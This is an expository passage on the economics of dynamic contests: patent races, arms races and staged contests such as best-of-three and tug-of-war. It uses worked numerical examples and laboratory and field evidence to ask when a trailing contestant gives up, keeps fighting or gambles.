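One step further back, the leader has two steps left and the laggard has three. If the laggard rushes, the best it can now hope for is to draw level with one step to go. That is worth 30 instead of 50, because another expensive round follows. The same reasoning gives the outcomes at the remaining positions.

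| Steps left (leader, laggard) | Laggard quits | Laggard rushes | Leader rushes | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 70% | 30% | 60% | 80 |
| 2, 3 | 85% | 15% | 33% | 80 |
| 3, 4 | 78% | 22% | 33% | 72 |
| 4, 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 80 |

In the last row the laggard gives up for certain. Catching up with three steps left would cost 20 but be worth only 10, because both firms would then have to rush twice. A firm one step behind therefore gives up when the finish is far away but may keep competing when it is near.

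In every row the laggard's expected payoff is zero, the same as if it quit. A firm two or more steps behind therefore quits, because rushing would cost it 20 and still leave it behind, in a position worth nothing. The leader then finishes one cheap step at a time.

A more valuable patent keeps the laggard competing for longer. If the patent were worth 150, drawing level with three steps left would be worth 35, so the laggard in the last row would sometimes try to catch up. Faster news makes the laggard give up sooner. If firms learned of each other's work twice as often, the largest gap that a laggard might try to close would shrink from one step to half a step. With no delay, the firms would compete only when level, and the race would again end as soon as one of them got ahead.

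Firms also waste money when the race is level. If two firms each have four steps left, both would rush to the end and spend 80 between them, whereas a single firm would have spent 20.

### From immediate exit to a gradual fall in effort

Christopher Harris and John Vickers worked on the same problem at about the same time. Vickers's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), describes their first model, in which two firms repeatedly respond to each other's moves. The state of the race is the distance each firm still has to cover. Harris and Vickers wanted to know how far ahead a firm must be before its rival gives up.

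Whether a lead is large enough to make the rival stop spending depends on each firm's distance from the finish, how much it values the patent, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research. A firm that is further from the finish may therefore have the advantage. Usually one firm's advantage is so large that it behaves as though it had no rival, and any real competition happens only at the start.

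Vickers applied this to a monopolist racing against a firm that wants to enter its market. The monopolist probably wants the patent more, since losing it would also mean losing the monopoly, so its threat to continue is more believable. In a related model, a firm has a further advantage if its only aim is to stop its rival from winning.

These models have no uncertainty, which Vickers considered their least satisfactory feature. Harris and Vickers's 1987 paper added uncertainty by dividing the race into stages. A firm's effort determines its chance of completing its current stage in the next short interval, and the first firm to complete all the stages wins. Within a stage the race is memoryless, as in Loury's model, but the number of stages left records each firm's past progress, so firms can be ahead or behind.

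A small example of this kind shows the effect of uncertainty. Suppose the prize is 100, the firms don't mind waiting, and the running cost of research rises with the square of effort, so that doubling a firm's chance of success costs four times as much. A firm's best effort is then proportional to what it would gain by completing its current stage. When each firm has one stage left, each wins 50 on average and spends about 17 on research, so the position is worth 33 to each. Working backwards from there gives the following efforts, scaled so that effort in that level position is 100.

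| Stages left (leader, laggard) | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Laggard's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1, 2 | 57 | 38 | 20% |
| 1, 3 | 25 | 10 | 6% |

In this example, the laggard's effort shrinks as the gap widens but never stops, because a small effort costs very little and always has some chance of succeeding. The leader's effort drops more steeply than it usually would, because the leader here doesn't mind waiting and so has less reason to finish soon.

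The leader outspends the laggard because it has more to gain from the next success. In the second row, finishing would raise the value of the leader's position from 62 to 100, a gain of 38. Success would raise the value of the laggard's position from 8 to only 33, a gain of 25, because, as Konrad explains, the laggard would only draw level. In *A Theory of Rivalry*, Rasmusen (1989) adds that a leader who stays ahead also avoids the extra effort of a level contest, though this comes from a simpler model with only three positions (ahead, level and behind).

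A second reason applies even to a firm without a rival. Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro pointed out in 1987 that such a firm tends to work harder as it nears the end, because the final discovery brings the whole prize, while an early one only gives it the right to continue.

Together these effects tend to make leads grow. The later paper *Racing Under Uncertainty* reformulates the race with continuous progress and allows the firms to differ. The laggard is still discouraged in the cases it solves exactly. Vickers also studied a tug-of-war, in which a firm wins by getting a set number of stages ahead, and found that effort drops sharply once either firm has a lead.

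### When knowledge lets the leader coast

In all the staged models, past success brings the leader closer to the prize, but the leader cannot win without further work. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) changed this assumption and got the opposite result.

In this model a firm makes the discovery at the rate

$$h = \lambda u + \gamma z^{\psi}$$

where *u* is its current research and *z* is the knowledge it has built up, some of which may fade over time. λ and γ set how much each of them matters, and ψ sets whether extra knowledge becomes more or less useful as it accumulates. If γ is zero, knowledge counts for nothing and the race is memoryless.

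The plus sign means that knowledge can produce the discovery with no further spending. In one of Doraszelski's examples, a laboratory grows bacterial cultures, and cultures started last month may succeed this month even if the laboratory starts no new ones. A firm with many cultures already growing can therefore afford to cut its spending, unlike a firm with few.

Equations like these have no exact solution, so Doraszelski solved them numerically for 1,458 combinations of assumptions, setting aside a few per cent in which the calculations were unreliable. In the half where each addition to knowledge was equally useful (ψ = 1), the laggard always outspent the leader and narrowed the gap. Total spending was also highest when the firms were unequal, whereas in the staged models it peaks when they are level.

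The laggard remained less likely to win even as it caught up in knowledge. In one example, the leader started with 1.5 times the knowledge at which firms eventually settle, and the laggard started with none. The laggard's chance of winning was 14% if the race ended almost immediately and 28% over the race as a whole. The leader could ease off because it lost little of its advantage by doing so.

The result is much weaker when knowledge becomes more useful the more a firm has (ψ = 2). The laggard outspent the leader at every gap in only 13% of those cases. More often, a laggard that knew little spent less than the leader at first and began to chase only after building up enough knowledge. Doraszelski suggests that multiplying knowledge by current research, instead of adding them, would make leads more likely to grow in the model. A company with excellent past research but no current staff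 would then have no chance of a discovery, which seems more realistic in many fields.

A laggard may even spend more because its rival has advanced. If the leader is likely to finish soon, the laggard will not have to sustain an expensive effort for long, so a short burst of spending can be worthwhile. This happens only when the laggard already knows a good deal, and is more likely when the patent is valuable.

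Doraszelski's main real example is the race to sequence the human genome. In 1998 a private company, Celera Genomics, challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project, which had started years earlier. The project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and worked much faster in 1999, but by Doraszelski's account Celera still beat it to a draft in 2000. (The two sides announced their drafts together that June, so other people might call it a tie.)

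Celera wasn't discouraged by starting behind. The Human Genome Project's behavior fits less well, since a leader that could ease off and rely on what it already knew should not have needed to speed up. It looks more like a leader that had no rival at first and sped up when one appeared.

### When losing the race does not end the rivalry

The loser of a patent race can stop spending once the race is over, but competition between states over weapons technology often has no such end point. Koubi (1999), in *Military Technology Races*, gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defense program of the 1980s. If it had worked, it might have greatly reduced the value of the Soviet nuclear arsenal, but the Soviet Union would still have been a rival, with even more reason to develop a countermeasure.

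In Koubi's 1999 model no state can win outright, and the laggard raises its spending. The model assumes that being behind harms the laggard until it catches up. Suppose each year behind reduces a state's payoff by 10. A program that costs 30 and shortens this period by five years is then worth having, even if the state never takes the lead. In a patent race the same program would be worth nothing to a firm bound to come second.

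Koubi's earlier model, in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (1998), gives a different answer. In it, states spend most on a new weapon when they are level, the leader outspends the laggard, and both increase their efforts as the laggard catches up. To predict how the laggard will respond, one therefore has to know what it would suffer by staying behind, not only that the race is military.

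Vickers found something similar for firms that compete over one innovation after another. If competition to sell the resulting products is intense, one firm may become more and more dominant, but if it is mild, the firms may take turns in the lead. Rasmusen called the question of whether laggards try harder the Avis Question, after the car-rental company's slogan, and wrote that "Merely to answer the Avis Question for a particular model is useless." A model is useful if it isolates a reason why laggards would or wouldn't try harder, but researchers still have to find out which reason is strongest in a given race.

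### Patent races in the laboratory

Daniel Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model in an experiment with 36 participants, published in 2002. An earlier version, *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), reports that leaders invested more than laggards only when the laggards were a long way behind, and that the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened. Level competitors invested more near the finish, as the model predicts, but participants generally invested more as they progressed, so the increase may have had little to do with rivalry. Zizzo concluded that the theory had only limited support. With 36 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it should have detected a race that was effectively over.

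Dario Silipo's experiment, published in 2005, used the model of Fudenberg and colleagues but let participants cooperate on research. Silipo varied the prize's value and how unequal the starting positions were. Pairs who started level cooperated more often than unequal pairs, but tended to stop cooperating as they neared the finish. Among pairs who did not cooperate, Silipo found some evidence that laggards gave up once the leader was far enough ahead.

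Kassab and Xie (2025) ran the largest of these tests, reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*. In Montreal, 94 people each played ten two-player races, for a total of 470 races. The rules resemble those of the race worked out above. In each round a player could add zero, one or two points to their knowledge, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8, and the first to reach 16 points won a prize of 20. Players could see all of their opponent's earlier moves. If both invested in a round, each gained an extra point, which represents what rival firms learn from each other.

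Some pairs started level, and in others one player started two or four points ahead. Theory predicts that level players will both rush, and that a player two or more points behind will quit immediately.

As predicted, level players put in the most effort, followed by leaders and then laggards. In the longer races, where level players and laggards started 16 points from the finish, average effort per round was 1.65 for level players, 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for laggards. In the shorter races, where those two groups started 8 points away, the averages were 1.76, 1.54 and 0.96. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

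But laggards did not quit nearly as early as they should have.

| Points behind at the start of a round | Invested nothing | Added one point | Added two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 3 | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| 4 | 53% | 16% | 31% |

Most laggards rushed when they were two points behind, although theory predicts that they all give up at that distance. Leaders who were two points ahead rushed 73% of the time to protect their lead, when they should have taken cheap single steps. Nearly all laggards (94%) stopped investing only when they were five or more points behind.

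The discouragement effect therefore appears in this experiment, but it is gradual, whereas theory predicts a sudden stop. The figures probably exaggerate how strongly people react to large gaps, because a player who stops investing also falls further behind. Some players who were five points down had given up several rounds earlier. Chasing was also cheap, since a round of rushing cost 20 Canadian cents and the prize was worth five dollars.

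Laggards became less persistent with experience. Half of the sessions began with the long races and half with the short ones. In both orders, laggards' average effort fell in the second half of the session, from 1.10 to 0.95 in one group and from 0.97 to 0.59 in the other. In March and Sahm's lottery experiment, by contrast, the weaker side's effort rose over time. The difference may be that a laggard in this race that tries to catch up and fails can see exactly how little it achieved.

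Players also invested more after a round in which both gained the extra point. Kassab and Xie interpret this as an incentive effect of learning from a rival. It could also reflect persistence, since both players gain the extra point only when both invest, and people who invest in one round tend to invest again in the next.

In a 2018 experiment on step-by-step innovation by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, stronger competition in the product market led firms that were level to invest more and firms that were behind to invest less.

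Zizzo's experiment, in which luck played the largest role, found the least discouragement. Harris and Vickers's theory predicts that uncertainty weakens discouragement, but not that it removes it. Perhaps people who are behind in a race that depends heavily on luck overestimate their chance of a comeback.

### Disk drives and patent applications

Evidence from real industries mostly goes against the prediction that the firm behind stops spending. Josh Lerner's 1997 study of the disk-drive industry compared each firm's technology with the best available, and according to Doraszelski's summary, firms trailing the leader were more likely to innovate. Tarun Khanna found similar catching up among makers of high-end computers, and a 1973 study of the chemical industry found that firms raised their research spending when rivals did.

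This is good evidence against the idea that a small lead drives everyone else out, but weaker evidence about a single race with one prize. A disk-drive maker that loses one generation of products can compete in the next, and meanwhile loses customers every month its drives are worse. It is more like a state in Koubi's 1999 model than a firm chasing one patent. A firm that is behind may also improve more easily, because it can copy what the leader has already shown to work.

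Individual patent races are hard to study because the loser usually leaves no patent behind. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, identified some of the losers through rejected applications. The American patent office generally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so a second firm can apply for the same invention without knowing that it has already lost. An examiner then rejects the overlapping claims and cites the earlier application. In an early near-tie, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for the telephone on February 14, 1876.

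By this method, 10% to 11% of patents were in a race, with the highest concentration in information technology. Many firms do keep going until late in development. But as Thompson and Kuhn acknowledge, the method misses any race in which one side dropped out early. If nine out of ten laggards quit in the first year, only the tenth would appear in the data. So the figure shows that not all laggards quit immediately, but it can't show how many do.

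The applications also don't show whether the second firm knew it was behind. They stay secret for 18 months, a real case of the information delay in Fudenberg and colleagues' model, so some of these firms may have kept spending only because they did not know about the lead that would have made them stop.

Losing such a race is also less damaging than the models assume. The losing firm often still gets a narrower patent on whatever its rival has not claimed, and Thompson and Kuhn found that what firms learned during the race typically helped losers as well as winners. Winners were only 11% more likely than losers to do related research afterwards. A lagging firm that expects to keep part of the prize and use its knowledge elsewhere has a reason to continue that it would lack in a winner-take-all race.

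## Contests fought in stages: best-of-three and the tug-of-war

Harris and Vickers's patent race also had stages, but firms could spend money at any moment and a stage could last any length of time. In a simpler kind of staged contest, two contestants fight a series of separate battles, like the sets of a tennis match. They choose their efforts for each battle simultaneously, and both know the score before the next one begins. Each battle is then a one-shot contest, and the remaining problem is to work out how much winning it is worth.

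Presidential primaries, wars and long lawsuits all have roughly this form. Deng and colleagues give the example of Apple and Samsung, which fought over patents in several countries' courts from 2011 to 2018.

### A best-of-three contest solved backwards

Suppose two equally able sides compete for a prize of 1, which goes to the first to win two battles. Konrad solves contests like this by working backwards.

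If the battles are all-pay auctions and the score is 1–1, the last battle is a single all-pay auction for a prize of 1. Equal rivals' bids add up to the whole prize on average, so being at 1–1 is worth 0 to each of them. At 1–0, the leader gets 1 by winning the next battle and 0 by losing it. The laggard gets 0 either way, because winning only brings it to 1–1, so it bids nothing and loses the match.

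The laggard gives up even though one win would restore an even chance of the prize, because the effort it would spend in the deciding battle would, on average, cancel out the value of that chance.

With lottery battles, luck softens the competition and leaves something for the contestants. At 1–1 each side spends 1/4 and has an even chance, so the position is worth 1/4 to each. At 1–0, the leader gets 1 by winning and 1/4 by losing, so it fights for 3/4. The laggard gets 1/4 by winning and nothing by losing, so it fights for 1/4. Putting these two stakes into the formulas for a lottery contest with unequal prizes gives

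$$\text{leader: } \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2 \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{9}{64}, \qquad \text{laggard: } \tfrac{3}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 = \tfrac{3}{64}$$

The laggard spends a third as much as the leader and wins the battle one time in four. It then has to win the decider too, so it wins the match one time in eight.

The same arithmetic shows why the first battle is so fierce. Net of spending on later battles, a 1–0 lead is worth 43/64 and a 1–0 deficit is worth 1/64. Winning the first battle is therefore worth 42/64, or about 0.66, and each side spends a quarter of that, about 0.16.

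If the laggard did not ease off and both sides always spent the same amount in the second battle, winning the first battle would be worth only 1/2, and each side would spend 0.125 on it. Both sides actually spend almost a third more than that on the first battle, because they foresee that whoever loses it will be discouraged.

The discouragement effect is most extreme in all-pay battles. Whoever wins the first battle collects the prize without another fight, so the two sides spend the entire value of the prize on that battle.

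| Score | All-pay: leader's average effort | All-pay: laggard's average effort | Lottery: leader's effort | Lottery: laggard's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1–0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 1–1 (never reached in the all-pay version) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In 2006, Tilman Klumpp and Mattias Polborn applied this reasoning to American presidential primaries. They interpreted the "New Hampshire effect", the large influence of an early primary on the rest of the campaign, as a case of discouragement. When a candidate wins early, perhaps by luck, rivals have less reason to spend. But early winners also attract press coverage and donations, which would produce much the same pattern.

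### Strength against position

So far the two sides have been equally strong. Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, solve the all-pay version for sides that value the prize differently. The favorite is the side with the larger product of its own value for the prize and the number of battles its rival still needs to win. The favorite has a positive continuation value, and the other side's is zero.

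Suppose A values the prize at 100 and B values it at 60, and each must win three battles. Multiplying each side's value by the number of wins its rival still needs gives 300 for A and 180 for B, a gap so wide that B gives up at once. If B instead starts one battle ahead and needs only two wins, the products are 200 and 180, and both sides fight. A is still the favorite, with a 62.5% chance of winning the next battle and about a 58% chance of winning the prize. But if A loses that battle, it still needs three wins and B needs only one. The products are then 100 and 180, and A gives up.

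A strong contestant may keep fighting when behind, and a small lead in battles may be just enough to keep a weak contestant from quitting.

Since past spending does not affect these calculations, total spending can grow very large if the lead keeps changing hands. Konrad and Kovenock show that in a race to *n* wins, one side could spend nearly *n* times the value of the prize, though average total spending never exceeds that value. They suggest this as one reason wars can cost more than what the two sides are fighting over.

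### The tug-of-war

A side wins a tug-of-war by getting a set number of battles ahead. Every loss cancels an earlier win, so the contest can in principle last forever. *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2005) solves the version with all-pay battles, assuming that both sides prefer to win the prize sooner.

In the tug-of-war, two equal rivals fight only when they are level. As in the best-of-three contest, the trailing rival has nothing to gain from drawing level, because the effort both sides would then make would use up the value of winning. Whoever wins the battle at the midpoint therefore moves to final victory unopposed, however many steps remain.

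If the rivals are unequal, they usually fight in two neighboring positions, which Konrad and Kovenock call tipping states. Suppose a side must get three battles ahead to win, A values the prize at 100 and B at 90, and the prize loses a tenth of its value with each battle. The two sides then fight only when they are level or B is one ahead.

At the level position, A wins the battle 76% of the time and then meets no more resistance. If B wins it, B becomes the favorite by the same margin, since A now has further to go. A wants the prize only slightly more than B does, but gets it about 81% of the time overall, compared with 55% in a single all-pay auction.

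If the difference were slightly larger, with A valuing the prize at more than about 1.23 times what B does, B would give up even from the midpoint and there would be no fight. The more patient the two sides are, the smaller the difference needed. Konrad and Kovenock suggest this may help explain why organisations split decisions into several stages and why animals form hierarchies, since both arrangements can settle a dispute with less fighting than a single contest.

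This result changes considerably when luck helps decide each battle. Karagözoğlu, Sağlam and Turan (2020), in *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War*, replaced the all-pay battles with lottery battles and found that both sides keep spending until the last battle. The table below shows results from their equations when a side must get three battles ahead to win, with effort scaled so that each side spends 100 when they are level.

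| Size of the lead | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Laggard's chance in the next battle | Laggard's chance of final victory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 battle | 110 | 70 | 39% | 24% |
| 2 battles | 93 | 37 | 29% | 7% |

The leader works hardest when it is one battle ahead, while the laggard's effort falls steadily as the gap widens. The ratio of their efforts depends only on the size of the lead. A laggard two battles behind exerts 40% as much effort as the leader, whether winning requires a lead of three battles or thirty.

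In the example based on Harris and Vickers's race, the laggard persists partly because costs rise with the square of effort, so a small first effort costs almost nothing. But the laggard also keeps fighting in the best-of-three lottery contest above, where costs don't start out that low. The amount of luck in each battle therefore seems to matter more to whether the laggard quits than how costs rise with effort.

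### Which rules cause discouragement

Deng and colleagues (2026) attribute discouragement in staged contests to a property of the rules called exchangeability, which means that only the number of wins matters, whatever their order. In a best-of-three match, a win followed by a loss leads to the same deciding battle as a loss followed by a win. An early win therefore keeps its full value for the rest of the contest, and a side that gets ahead can go on adding to its lead.

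In an exchangeable contest between equals, total effort provably stays below the value of the prize by at least a fixed fraction, no matter how long the contest is. In a tug-of-war, a frontrunner with a large enough lead is almost certain to win, even if the finish is a long way off.

Some contests instead go to the first side to win a set number of battles in a row. One loss wipes out a winning streak, so the order of wins matters. As the required streak gets longer, total effort approaches the value of the prize, and a lead of any given size gives almost no advantage.

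The three contests below differ in what the laggard faces after losing the first battle. In each, the leader wins the contest by winning the next battle. Each battle is a lottery, the cost of effort equals the effort, and the prize is 1.

| Rule for final victory | Laggard's effort | Laggard's chance in the next battle | Laggard's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get two battles ahead | 0.03 | 19% | 9% |
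| Win two out of three | 0.05 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Win two in a row | 0.11 | 33% | 25% |

Under the first two rules, a win only ties the laggard with the leader. When the prize goes to whoever wins two in a row, a win puts the laggard ahead, and the laggard spends more than twice as much as in the best-of-three contest.

Deng and colleagues also give a general condition, called transient dominance, for total effort to come close to the value of the prize. Each side must be almost certain to reach a position, before the contest ends, where it expects to gain almost nothing. In practice, this means the lead must be almost certain to change hands. A tug-of-war meets the condition if it occasionally returns to the starting position at random and the lead needed to win is large.

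In a long series of rounds in which an incumbent defends its position against a challenger, the incumbent may have a large advantage in every round and still lose one eventually. Deng and colleagues compare this with markets in which a new technology reopens the competition, as smartphones did for Nokia and digital photography did for Kodak.

These theorems concern total effort, which can be high even when the laggard gives up. In the all-pay best-of-three contest, which is exchangeable, the laggard quits after a single loss, yet the two sides together spend the full value of the prize, all of it in the first battle. The theorems do not cover that contest because they assume that chances change smoothly with effort. For predicting whether a particular laggard will continue, it is more useful to ask how much one success would improve its position.

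### Prizes for single battles

A laggard with little hope of the main prize may still fight if each battle has a prize of its own. A Formula One driver who cannot win the championship can still win the next Grand Prix. A firm behind in a patent race may solve a technical problem that makes its existing products cheaper to produce.

Konrad and Kovenock add prizes for individual battles to their all-pay race and find that both sides then fight at every score. Suppose two equal rivals play a best-of-five match for a final prize of 100, and each battle is worth another 10. At 2–0, neither side's continuation value depends on the next battle, because the leader will still be ahead even if it loses. Both therefore fight only for the 10, and each has an even chance of winning it.

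At 2–1, the leader would lose its advantage if it lost the next battle, so it has 110 at stake while the laggard still has 10. The laggard's chance of winning that battle drops to 4.5%, much lower than when it is two behind.

In this example, a side that is 2–0 down comes back to win only 1% of the time, although Konrad and Kovenock write that a contestant who is far behind can win the final prize "with a considerable probability". Even if each battle were worth as much as the final prize, the figure would be about 6%, half what it would be if coin tosses decided the remaining battles. Prizes for single battles keep the laggard spending but do much less to improve its chance of overall victory.

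### Penalties for final defeat

A severe penalty for losing can also keep a laggard fighting, as in Alan Gelder's 2014 paper on last stands, *From Custer to Thermopylae*.

A penalty for losing does not always keep the laggard from giving up. Suppose the winner of the all-pay best-of-three contest gains 100 and the loser loses 300. At 1–1 each side has 400 at stake, and the bids of two equal rivals add up to 400 on average. Each therefore expects to end up 300 worse off, the same as if it had already lost. At 1–0 the laggard gains nothing by drawing level, so it still gives up.

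A last stand makes more sense if winning one battle can bring the laggard something other than another ruinous fight, such as a stalemate. Konrad describes a tug-of-war, based on a model by Preston McAfee, in which a side loses more from defeat than it gains from victory. Suppose again that victory is worth 100 and defeat is worth −300, that a lasting stalemate is worth 0 to both sides, and that the laggard is one battle from final defeat. If it wins this battle, the contest returns to the stalemate.

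The leader then has 100 at stake and the laggard has 300. In an all-pay battle with these stakes, the laggard, though close to losing the contest, spends 50 on average, about three times the leader's 17, and wins the battle five times out of six.

The leader's expected payoff from this battle is zero, so it has no reason to push its rival to the brink of defeat. The laggard would expect to lose 100 there, so it also wants to avoid that point. Konrad notes that both sides may therefore exert no effort and remain near the middle forever. But Karagözoğlu and colleagues report that a later model by Agastya and McAfee also has an equilibrium in which effort rises as either side gets close to winning.

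A side that is behind may also fight to delay its loss. Suppose the same payoffs apply to an all-pay best-of-five match, and future gains and losses count for 10% less with each battle. A side that is 2–0 down gains 27 by winning the next battle, because it puts off the loss of 300. The leader gains only 33 by winning it, since it will still be ahead if it loses. The laggard therefore wins this battle about 40% of the time, whereas without the 300 penalty it would have given up. Its chance of winning the whole match is still below 1%. An observer could mistake this effort to delay the loss for belief in a comeback.

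### Staged contests in the laboratory

Deck and Sheremeta (2015), in *Tug-of-War in the Laboratory*, tested the all-pay tug-of-war, in which theory predicts one hard-fought battle, after which the loser gives up. According to Karagözoğlu and colleagues, participants spent less than predicted in the first battle and more than predicted in later ones. Spending rose the longer a contest lasted. People who fell behind did not treat the first defeat as final. This behavior is closer to what the lottery version of the theory predicts, although luck played no part in the experiment's battles.

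*Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025) reports an experiment at NYU Abu Dhabi in which 180 students each played 20 games with two rounds of bidding. They faced a new random opponent in each game, for a prize of 20 dirhams. Both players bid, learned something about the other's first bid, and bid again. The player with the higher total won, and both paid everything they had bid. Depending on the game, players learned their opponent's exact first bid, only whether it was higher or lower than their own, or only whether it had reached 5 or 10 dirhams.

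The player who bids more in the first round starts the second with a lead equal to the difference between the bids. In theory, if that lead is half the value of the prize, each player should stop bidding half the time. The table compares the theory with predictions from the study's regressions for games in which players saw the exact bids. The lead in the table is 10 dirhams, over an opponent who bid nothing in the first round.

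| | Theory | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leader adds nothing | 50% | 15% |
| Laggard adds nothing | 50% | 48% |
| Leader's average second bid | 2.5 | about 8 |
| Laggard's average second bid | 7.5 | about 8 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that discouragement appears only when the head start is large enough, and that it is weaker than predicted. Estimated second bids rise slightly with the size of the lead until it reaches about a fifth of the prize, then fall. The table suggests that the effect is weaker than predicted mostly because of how leaders behaved. With a lead of this size, laggards dropped out about as often as predicted, but leaders kept bidding when they could have relied on their lead. Stronger players in March and Sahm's lottery experiment also failed to ease off. The estimates are rough, however, because the regressions explain only 1% or 2% of the variation in second bids.

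Players also seemed to be influenced by money they had already spent. When both had bid in the first round, the smaller of the two bids cancelled out and should not have affected later bidding. Yet for each extra 2 dirhams of such spending, laggards were about 7 percentage points less likely to drop out, and their second bids were about 1 dirham higher. This looks like the sunk-cost fallacy, which is continuing with something because one has already paid for it. But players chose their own first bids, so part of the pattern may be that keen bidders bid more in both rounds.

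What people learned about their opponents had no detectable effect on total bids, as the theory predicts. Average total bids were 7% to 9% above the value of the prize in every version.

In *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, Klein and Schmutzler (2021) studied how the division of the prize affects people who have fallen behind. In Zurich, 96 students played 30 two-period contests each. In each period a player chose an effort from 0 to 55, and the computer added a random number to get the player's performance. In one version, a single prize of 300 points went to the player with the higher total performance over both periods. In another, each period had its own prize of 150 points, and the first period's result did not carry over to the second.

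In theory, leaders and laggards should exert equal effort in the second period of both versions. In practice, laggards tried less hard than leaders who had made the same first-period effort when there was a single prize, and harder when there were two. Klein and Schmutzler call these responses intimidation and revenge, respectively. Together they help explain why the single prize raised average effort by only about 10%, rather than the predicted 41%.

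In the two-prize version, players who had lost a battle were not behind in the next one. Their extra effort shows that losing can be motivating in itself, but it is little evidence of how people respond to a rival's lead.

Laggards in the single-prize version also varied widely around the average. About a quarter chose the lowest possible effort, and most of them were far behind. Almost as many chose the highest, and most of those were close to the leader. Klein and Schmutzler suggest that people differ in how much they enjoy winning and in what they infer from a rival's good result, so the same deficit can make one person quit and another try as hard as possible. They developed this explanation to fit the results, so it still needs a separate test.

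## A trailing contestant who can choose to gamble

In the contests described so far, a trailing contestant mostly decides how hard to work. In many contests it can also gamble, as when a firm drops a proven design for an untested one or a losing general risks his whole army on a surprise attack. This complicates the discouragement effect, because a contestant too far behind to catch up through ordinary effort may still have a reason to keep competing.

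### How a gamble helps the side that is behind

Suppose that the laggard is behind by *d*, in whatever units measure performance, and that a single stroke of luck decides the contest. Luck is as likely to be bad as good and follows the normal distribution, or bell curve. Its spread (standard deviation) is σ, and about two-thirds of results fall within one σ of the average. The laggard wins if its luck is better than *d*, so its chance of winning is

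$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations. Only the ratio of the gap to the spread matters.

The table shows what happens to a contestant who is 2 behind when the prize is 100. The last column gives the value of working hard enough to close the gap from 2 to 1.5.

| Spread σ | Chance of winning from 2 behind | Chance from 1.5 behind | Value of closing the gap |
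|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 22.7% | 6.8 |
| 4 | 30.9% | 35.4% | 4.5 |

Raising the spread from 1 to 4 makes the laggard about 13 times as likely to win, even though its average luck is still zero. Very bad luck does the laggard no harm, since a heavy loss is no worse than a narrow one. The same change cuts the leader's chance of winning from 97.7% to 69.1%, so the leader would prefer that luck play no part.

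The effect on the laggard's effort is less obvious. A small unit of extra effort raises the chance of winning by

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where φ is the height of the bell curve. Effort pays off when the finish is likely to be close. With a small spread, a close finish is rare because the leader nearly always wins comfortably. With a very large spread it is rare because luck usually puts one side or the other far in front. Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives −1/σ + d²/σ³ = 0, so the return to effort is greatest when σ equals *d*.

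If closing the gap from 2 to 1.5 costs 5, the laggard in the table will do it only when the spread is 2. Switching from the safe method to this gamble gives the laggard a reason to work again. A bigger gamble removes that reason, because the laggard can rely on luck instead.

A gamble can even be worth taking when it makes the average result worse. Suppose it sets the laggard back by *m* on average but raises the spread from *s* to *S*. It improves the chance of winning if (d + m)/S is less than d/s, which means

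$$d > \frac{m\,s}{S - s}$$

If a gamble reduces progress by 1 unit on average and doubles the spread from 1 to 2, it helps any contestant who is more than 1 unit behind. For a contestant 2 units behind, it raises the chance of winning from 2.3% to 6.7%. A contestant only half a unit behind should refuse it.

### The cost of staying in

So far staying in the contest has been free. Now let it cost *c*, let the prize be worth *V*, and call the largest spread available to the laggard *S*. The laggard stays only if

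$$V\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{S}\right)\right] \ge c$$

With a prize of 100 and a cost of 10, the trailing contestant needs a 10% chance of winning, so it quits once *d* exceeds 1.28 times *S*. With a prize of 1,000, a 1% chance is enough and the limit is 2.33 times *S*. Making the prize ten times as large less than doubles the limit because very large strokes of luck are rare.

Suppose the prize is 100 and the cost is 10, and the ordinary method has a spread of 1 and the gamble a spread of 2. A contestant who is 1 behind would stay in without the gamble, but takes it because it raises the chance of winning from 15.9% to 30.9%. At 2 behind, the expected winnings from the ordinary method no longer cover the cost, but those from the gamble are 15.9. At 3 behind, even the gamble has only a 6.7% chance of winning, which is too low to cover the cost, so the contestant quits.

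When staying in the contest is costly and risk is limited, laggards a moderate distance behind gamble and those further behind quit. If staying and gambling are both free, a laggard never quits, however large the gap, because any chance of the prize is better than none. Letting the laggard choose any spread of outcomes has nearly the same effect. The chance of winning approaches 50% as the spread grows, so the laggard quits only if staying costs about half the prize or more.

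The answer therefore depends heavily on what limits the gamble. *Gambling in Contests* (2022) lets contestants add a random amount that averages zero to their effort, but they can lose no more than the effort they staked. Suppose a laggard is 80 units behind a leader who has stopped working, and a tie wins the prize of 100. The laggard can put in 20 units of effort and take a fair bet with a 25% chance of turning them into 80. That chance is worth 25, which is 5 more than the effort staked. If the lead is 120, the same effort gives a one-in-six chance, which is worth less than 17 and so less than the 20 staked.

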